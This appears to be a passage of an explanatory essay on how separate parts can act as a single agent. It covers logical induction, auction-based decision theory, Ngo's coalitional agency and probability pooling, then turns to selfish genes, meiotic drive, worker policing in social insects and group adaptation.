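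The intact system did far better on the same task, which was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. It earned a reward only for a finished copy. Starting from random code, it learned to solve almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 commercial sliding puzzles. Some runs used a hand-written function that counted the blocks already in place. The comparison shows that secure ownership helped these programs, but it is little evidence of how they would fare against later learning methods, because the competing methods were those available in 2000.

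*Economy of Minds* rebuilds the machine with a language model. All the parts run on the same model, but each has its own prompt, bid and wealth.

A Hayek machine acts like one agent partly because its parts already share a goal. They all need money, and under the three rules only solving the problem brings in more of it. Two parts that worked toward different puzzles would still compete, but the size of the rewards would determine which puzzle the machine pursued.

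### A market in mathematical claims

Parts may also disagree about facts, including mathematical ones. Probability theory gives little help with the mathematical disagreements, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be certain of it without doing the calculation.

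*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose beliefs can start out inconsistent and improve. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" produces a growing list of theorems. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

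- A trader is a rule that decides each day what to buy and sell. Its orders must depend continuously on the prices so far, so a tiny change in price can't make them jump.
- A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- To value a trader's cash and shares on day n, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published by then, using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such labellings, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

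Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day may put another 50 cents at risk each day until the theorem is published, but then gains 50 cents a day without risk. This market is not a logical inductor, because the trader's possible losses are limited and the gains are not.

A trader can exploit inconsistent prices in the same way. Suppose the process has published a proof that sentences A and B can't both be true. Shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, but a share in "A or B" costs 60 cents. A trader can sell a share in "A or B", buy one share each in A and B, and keep 10 cents. If either sentence is true, the trader receives $1 and owes $1, and if neither is true, nobody owes anything. The trader can repeat this every day as long as the gap lasts.

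A trader can also exploit a price that swings forever between, say, 40 and 60 cents by buying low, selling high and never holding more than one share. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove that every price in a logical inductor settles down, and that the final prices obey all the laws of probability. Sentences with proofs end up at $1, and sentences with disproofs end up at $0.

"Logical Induction" also proves that a computer program can run such a market. On day n, the program combines the first n traders on a list that eventually includes every efficient one, limiting their budgets and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market,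 the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains, while the other traders could lose only a limited amount. The combined trader would then gain more than $1, which is impossible, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The search for prices works only because the traders' orders change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. But a trader who shifts continuously from buying at low prices to selling at high ones will neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and that price balances the market.

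Logical inductors can recognise patterns long before proofs are available. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee of speed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can give, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1. With such a rule, a computer could work out whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible in general. It would search for a proof while checking whether the price had missed one of the rule's deadlines. If the sentence had no proof, its price would settle below $1 and so eventually miss a deadline.

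"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical". A mind that worked this way would eventually be consistent, but at any given moment it might be badly wrong about something it could prove. The algorithm also has no method for choosing actions.

### From beliefs to decisions

Actions are harder to learn about than theorems, because an agent sees only the reward from the option it chose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses this by letting hypotheses bid for control, somewhat like programs in a Hayek machine. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays the amount it promised and keeps the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth.

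Hypotheses also receive small allowances. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but the amount each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit. A hypothesis that has run out of money, perhaps through bad luck, can therefore accumulate more and try again.

Suppose the agent has three competing hypotheses and must repeatedly choose between a known sum, which varies between 0 and 1, and a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a digit far into the binary expansion of π.

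- One recommends the known sum and promises exactly that. It always breaks even.
- One recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, it receives 0.5 on average and slowly becomes richer.
- One recommends the bet and promises 0.9. It loses an average of 0.4 whenever it wins the auction, until it can't afford to outbid the others.

The agent ends up taking the known sum when it is above ½ and the bet when it is below, with rare exceptions.

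Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a standard of rationality with two conditions. First, the agent's estimates of its rewards must not exceed the actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent does, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the hypothesis's predictions by a total that grows without limit. The agent can therefore ignore such a hypothesis only with evidence against it.

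The standard does not depend on what reward an untaken option would have given, which matters when other people can predict the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it doesn't. Whenever the agent takes the first option, it seems to have missed out on 1, but it would have got 0 by switching. An agent that meets the standard learns to take the ½ almost every time.

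More generally, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least some amount, its long-run average reward will be at least that much. So it can't keep losing to a money pump when it could safely refuse to trade. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate. In Ann and Bob's game, they could come arbitrarily close to both giving up their vetoes, whereas regret-matching would lead both to keep their vetoes. But the theorem allows many other results, including one where they nearly always keep their vetoes and are barely better off than if they had never met.

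These agents consider only the reward for the present decision, so they can't plan ahead. Their estimates also don't have to agree with each other the way a logical inductor's final prices do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger standard could ensure this agreement.

### A market, an auction and a vote

Ngo wants to combine these methods in a theory of minds as coalitions. *Coalitional agency* assumes that an agent's goals behave like parts that protect their own interests and can make binding agreements. Ngo acknowledges that it is unclear what would enforce these agreements without a court. His tentative answer, which resembles Ainslie's, is that if I break my past self's commitments, I have less reason to expect my future self to keep mine.

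In 2025 he proposed a different procedure for each kind of disagreement, aiming to ensure that no part could gain by lying. Averaging the parts' opinions does not prevent this. If one part thinks an event is 60% likely and another says 20%, the first can move the average to 60% by claiming to be certain.

| What the parts must settle | Procedure | Why Ngo chose it |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | A prediction market | Parts profit by correcting wrong or inconsistent prices |
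| What to do | An auction like Oesterheld and colleagues' | One plan gets control of every step, and must pay for what it promises |
| What to value | A vote | No later event can show which value was right |

For the vote, he suggests drawing one ballot at random, as Toby Ord and a co-author had proposed for people torn between moral theories. This removes the incentive to lie that voting rules usually create, because a part's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the part gets exactly what it wrote down. But the draw can leave every part worse off than a compromise would. Suppose two parts each value their own plan at 10, the other's plan at 0 and a compromise at 9. Both will vote for their own plan, which gives each an expected 5, although they could both have had 9. A mind that drew a new ballot for every decision would also be hard to describe as one agent. In Jørgensen and colleagues'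 simulation, countries that let a random citizen decide were the hardest to treat as single agents.

The auction doesn't guarantee honest bids either. Ngo argued that a rational part will never bid more than it expects to earn, but one reader replied that it might do so to mislead the others and profit later. Parts can also gain by bidding less than they expect to earn. If a part expects to earn $10 and its only rival will bid $6, it does best to bid just over $6.

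Another critic questioned whether the parts need these procedures. The critic argued that two merging agents should want a deal that can't be improved for both of them, and that they can get one by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that such a deal usually requires giving someone the power to carry it out, and that this person may stop caring about the other party's interests. He compared the situation to a marriage or a democracy, in which people keep some power of their own even though it makes their decisions less consistent.

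The critic's side answered that two computer programs could jointly build a successor, check its code and hand over everything they own to it. Ngo thought this would work if the code stated its goals explicitly, but not if the goals were contained in a neural network that nobody could interpret. Even explicit goals leave room for manipulation. A program that says it will be furious without cake could rewrite itself to make this true, and then bargain for more.

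Some also doubted Ngo's hope that one theory will cover parts of minds, whole people, companies and countries. The parts of a body live or die together, so they have a stronger reason to cooperate than separate people do. Ngo called his ideas vague and tentative, and he has not proved his central conjecture that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like these three procedures.

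### Merging what the parts want

Some of the theory now has theorems. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents each part by the probabilities it gives to a set of outcomes. These probabilities serve as both predictions and goals, so a part whose goal is to stay at home gives that outcome a high probability. A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, which is also the quantity that standard language-model training maximises.

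They compare two ways to merge the parts. Linear pooling takes an ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric average,

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where βᵢ is part i's weight, the weights add up to 1, and we rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1 too. A part gains from the merger if its expected utility is higher under the merged probabilities than under its own.

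We can build a numerical example with the recipe from their existence proof. Two equally weighted parts of a mind both favour a night at home, each giving it a probability of 0.792. The first gives the cinema 0.2 and the gym 0.008, while the second gives the cinema 0.008 and the gym 0.2. The geometric average is √(0.792 × 0.792) = 0.792 for home and √(0.2 × 0.008) = 0.04 each for the cinema and the gym. Dividing these by their sum, 0.872, gives merged probabilities of about 0.908 for home and 0.046 each for the cinema and the gym.

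| | Home | Cinema | Gym | First part's expected utility | Second part's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 79.2% | 20.0% | 0.8% | −0.545 | – |
| Second part alone | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% | – | −0.545 |
| Geometric average | 90.8% | 4.6% | 4.6% | −0.507 | −0.507 |
| Ordinary average | 79.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% | −0.854 | −0.854 |

Both parts gain from the geometric average and lose from the ordinary one. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, geometric averaging can make every part strictly better off in some groups, but in other groups no choice of weights can do this.

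With only two outcomes, two parts that differ can never both gain from merging, because the merged probability always lies between theirs. If one gives home a 60% chance and the other 80%, equal weights produce 71%. The first part gains from the increase, but the second does not, because it favoured a higher chance. If the two parts favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

Linear pooling amounts to picking a part at random, with chances equal to the weights, and letting it decide. It never benefits every part, however many outcomes there are, because the weighted sum of the parts' gains is always negative unless the parts are identical. This counts against the random ballot, which works in nearly the same way. Geometric averaging, though, rewards lying. If the first part claimed to give the gym only a 0.01% chance, its expected utility would rise from −0.507 to −0.323.

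The gains are also less impressive than they look, because each part would have an expected utility of −0.233 if it stayed at home every night, which is better than any row in the table. The merger helps by moving both parts towards the option both already liked best, rather than by resolving a conflict between them.

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the personas of a language model. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful persona but leaves the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. If the personas that agree with it keep their weight, an opposed persona must gain weight to offset the change. This result follows largely from the assumption that behaviour barely changes, and the theorem doesn't identify such personas in any real model.

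A merger that benefits a part can harm a smaller part within it. Lee and colleagues construct a part that gains by joining a group, then split it in two without changing the group's probabilities, and show that one of the halves can lose. So even when every part of a mind has agreed to a bargain, a smaller part inside one of them may still have a reason to undo it.

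## How does evolution make genes and cells act as one organism?

A fox hunts, hides and mates much as if all its genes and cells shared one goal, to leave as many descendants as possible. Natural selection doesn't guarantee this. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when this harms the organism. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours can also spread through a body and kill it. Genes and cells act as one organism mainly because they have few ways to benefit except by helping the whole organism.

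### A fair lottery for genes

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and put only one of them into each egg or sperm. The cell division that does this, meiosis, normally gives each copy a 50% chance of being included. Frank (2003) explains in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* that neither copy can then gain at the other's expense, so each can spread only by helping the animal have more offspring. Frank compares this to choosing a society's rules without knowing one's place in it.

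In meiotic drive, one of an animal's two copies of a gene gets into more than the usual half of its offspring. Suppose an animal would normally have ten offspring and pass each copy to five of them. A driving copy gets into 90% of the offspring but harms the animal, which has only seven. The copy still reaches 6.3 offspring on average, so it spreads. Once every animal has two driving copies, neither copy is passed on more often than the other, but every animal still has 30% fewer offspring.

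### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the other genes would stop such cheats, because they suffer the harm without sharing the advantage and are far more numerous. He compared them to a parliament that prevents a "cabal" of a few genes from profiting at the expense of the rest. The University of Oxford traces the metaphor to his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

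Some genes gain by distorting a trait of the organism. For example, a gene on the X chromosome can kill sperm carrying a Y, so that its carrier has mostly daughters. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, found that a gene that suppresses such a distorter spreads if suppression reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does.

For example, suppose a distorter of strength k gets into (1 + k)/2 of the offspring and reduces their number by k²/2, while suppressing it reduces the number of offspring by 1%.

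| Strength k | Offspring that inherit the distorter | Offspring lost | Does a suppressor spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.5% | No |
| 0.30 | 65% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 87% | 27% | Yes |

The weak distorter survives but does little harm. It is unlikely to stay weak, because stronger versions leave more copies. Without suppression, its strength would rise to about 0.73, where the loss of offspring cancels any further gain. Well before that, it becomes harmful enough for a suppressor to spread.

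New distorters keep appearing, so organisms may never be entirely free of them. Scott and West calculate that if distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is

kθ/(1 − θ),

where θ is the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion. In human females, the genes that would gain from having more daughters make up about 4% of the genome. Strong distorters of this kind would therefore have, on average, about 4% of the effect they would have without suppression.

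Fruit flies provide some evidence for the theory. In one species, populations with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression, and in two species, suppression evolved after experimenters introduced a distorter. Crossing different species can produce broods with very uneven sex ratios, because it separates distorters from the genes that suppressed them. Flies with normal sex ratios can therefore still carry suppressed distorters.

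The model leaves out drivers that gain an advantage without changing a trait, such as one in fruit flies that disables rival sperm. *Ancient gene drives* describes some that seem to have avoided both suppression and complete takeover, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. Suppressors can also be selfish. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* reports a yeast suppressor that protects only the spores that inherit it, and so benefits from the driver's poison.

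### Growing from a single cell

Cells cooperate for a different reason, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton made precise in 1964. A gene can spread by helping relatives, because they are likelier than strangers to carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favours helping if

rB > C,

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related.

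An animal usually develops from one fertilised egg, so its cells are genetically identical except for new mutations, and their relatedness, r, is 1. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the eggs or sperm it protects carry the same genes. If a body grew from several unrelated cells, each lineage would gain by producing a larger share of the eggs or sperm. Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm. After that, as Frank notes, the other cell lineages can gain only by helping the body.

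Cancer arises when mutation makes a body's cells different again. If a mutant lineage grows 10% more than its neighbours in each round of division, its size relative to theirs will increase nearly 14,000-fold after 100 rounds. This resembles the selection of traders by wealth, with cells in place of money. But the lineage normally dies with the body, and the next generation starts from single cells, so cancers can't usually improve from one generation to the next. A few cancers avoid this limit by spreading between animals, including one that spreads among dogs.

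### Police in the beehive

Members of an insect colony are related but not genetically identical. A worker bee can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males, or work for the colony. Suppose that if she works, she has two fewer offspring and a relative has three more.

| Situation | r | rB | C | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The queen mated once | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 | Work |
| The queen mated twice | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 | Lay eggs |
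| The queen mated twice, and others eat half the worker's eggs | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | Work |

Closer relatedness makes helping more valuable, while policing makes selfishness less valuable. Either can change the worker's best strategy.

In a real colony, the harm done by laying eggs also depends on how many other workers do it, since a colony in which nobody works will die. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate that without policing, the proportion of workers that lay eggs in a large colony should settle at (1 − r)/(1 + r). This is 14% if the queen mates once. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which reduces r to 0.3 and raises the prediction to 54%. Yet fewer than one in 1,000 honeybee workers lay eggs while the colony has a queen. When the queen is gone and policing stops, about 40% do.

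In 2006, the two biologists had compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. These are five of the ten species.

| Species | Relatedness of workers | Effectiveness of policing | Egg-laying workers, with queen | Egg-laying workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
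| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. Surprisingly, more workers laid eggs where they were more closely related. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where they were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Kinship does make workers more cooperative, but in colonies with a queen, policing has a much stronger effect than kinship.

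Ten species is a small sample, but bees in the genus *Melipona* provide separate evidence. Honeybee workers determine which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about 0.01% do. *Melipona* larvae grow in sealed, identical cells where workers can't control which ones become queens, and up to 20% do. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year, so the workers kill the rest.

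### Why members police each other

Policing other workers' eggs can help a worker pass on more of its genes. Frank gives a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons as ½, and to other workers' sons as ¼ + 1/(2n), where n is the number of males the queen mated with. If she mated once, workers are more closely related to each other's sons (¾) than to hers. If she mated ten times, their relatedness to each other's sons is only 0.3, so a worker gains by eating another worker's egg and leaving room for one of the queen's.

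This doesn't explain every case, since hornet workers police even though their queens usually mate once. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) argues that researchers had neglected a rival explanation, which is that egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that policing has other benefits but cite a later analysis of 90 species of ants, bees and wasps. In species whose workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males, compared with 14% in the other species.

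Frank also modelled policing that benefits the whole group. Without policing, and if competing does no direct harm to the competitor, members compete until the group's success falls to a fraction r of its maximum, where r is their relatedness. Policing can begin to spread if it uses less than a fraction 1 − r of a member's resources. Distant relatives therefore have more to gain from policing each other than close relatives do.

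Policing also rewards those who evade it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs in other bees' colonies, and these eggs escape policing, possibly because they smell like a queen's eggs. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who polices them.

### When can we treat a group as a maximiser?

Even if cooperation helps a group, selfishness may spread within it. Suppose there are two groups of four, and offspring behave like their parents.

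| | Helpers | Offspring per helper | Selfish members | Offspring per selfish member | Total offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The group with more helpers does better, but selfish members do better than helpers in both groups. Helpers fall from 50% of the population to 46% of the offspring (13 of 28). George Price's 1972 equation separates the two effects. Selection between groups adds about 7 percentage points to the helpers' share, and selection within groups subtracts about 11.

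Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), used this equation to ask when a group evolves as if it were maximising its own reproduction. They tested six links between natural selection and maximising, including that some rare new gene can spread if all groups fall equally short of the best possible design, and that every group already has the best design if no gene can spread.

| Kind of group | Links that hold |
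|---|---|
| Genetically identical members | All six |
| Different members, but no differences in expected reproduction within a group | Four |
| Different members who compete | None |

The two links described above fail for the second kind of group. A better design may require two members to carry a new gene, but while the gene is rare, a group that has it will usually have only one carrier. Members who each try to increase a shared payoff can get stuck in the same way, when whoever changes first lowers it.

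The theory can't explain how policing arises, because a group becomes a maximiser only after something has suppressed competition within it. Gardner and Grafen therefore argue that policing is a cause of group adaptation rather than an example of it.

Their model didn't separate queens from workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) added queens and sterile workers. Since only queens reproduce, there is no selection within colonies, and all six links hold if the queen's genes control how the colony develops and behaves. But this model doesn't distinguish males from females, so it leaves out a conflict Gardner and Grafen mentioned, in which even sterile workers can disagree with the queen about how many sons and daughters to raise.

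### Is the test too strict?

No real group is entirely free of internal selection. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober treat group adaptation as a matter of degree, which increases with the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them. On this view, the helpers in the two groups of four show some group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen reply that selection for what benefits the group doesn't make the group a maximiser. In the example, helpers are becoming rarer even though groups with more of them do better.

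In practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Gardner and Grafen accept treating a group as a maximiser if selection within it is negligible, and suggest that honeybee colonies meet this condition for most traits. Biologists already treat individual animals as maximisers, even though meiosis isn't perfectly fair.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, show that the verdict also depends on what counts as scope for selection. A group passes a first test if no gene now present would change in frequency, and a second if none could change even if the right variation existed. Genetically identical cells pass the first test because selection has no differences to act on. But if some cells leave more descendants than others, a mutation that made cells do so could spread, as in cancer, so the body fails the second test. A group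 whose members all have equal reproductive prospects passes both tests, even if their genes differ.

### Does an organism prefer to reproduce?

In Grafen's theory, as Okasha and Paternotte describe it, organisms that meet the conditions behave like economically rational agents. The theory defines a goal for these organisms but doesn't guarantee that they achieve it. For example, suppose only animals with one copy each of genes A and B can survive. When two survivors mate, half of their offspring inherit two copies of the same gene and die. Neither gene becomes more common as a result, so selection can leave the population in this state indefinitely.

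The animal also need not have the goal in mind. A fox may choose food and mates without any idea of descendants. Its choices reveal a preference for food, and the maximising theory explains why foxes came to have that preference. When circumstances change, a preference may no longer serve the goal. For example, people eat more sugar than is good for them because their ancestors rarely had enough.

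A group can seem to pursue its own survival even when selection has favoured only traits that help individuals. The biologist George Williams made this point by distinguishing a herd of fast deer from a fast herd of deer. If wolves eat the slowest deer, each generation will be faster and the herd will be better at escaping, but only because selection favoured deer that outran their neighbours.
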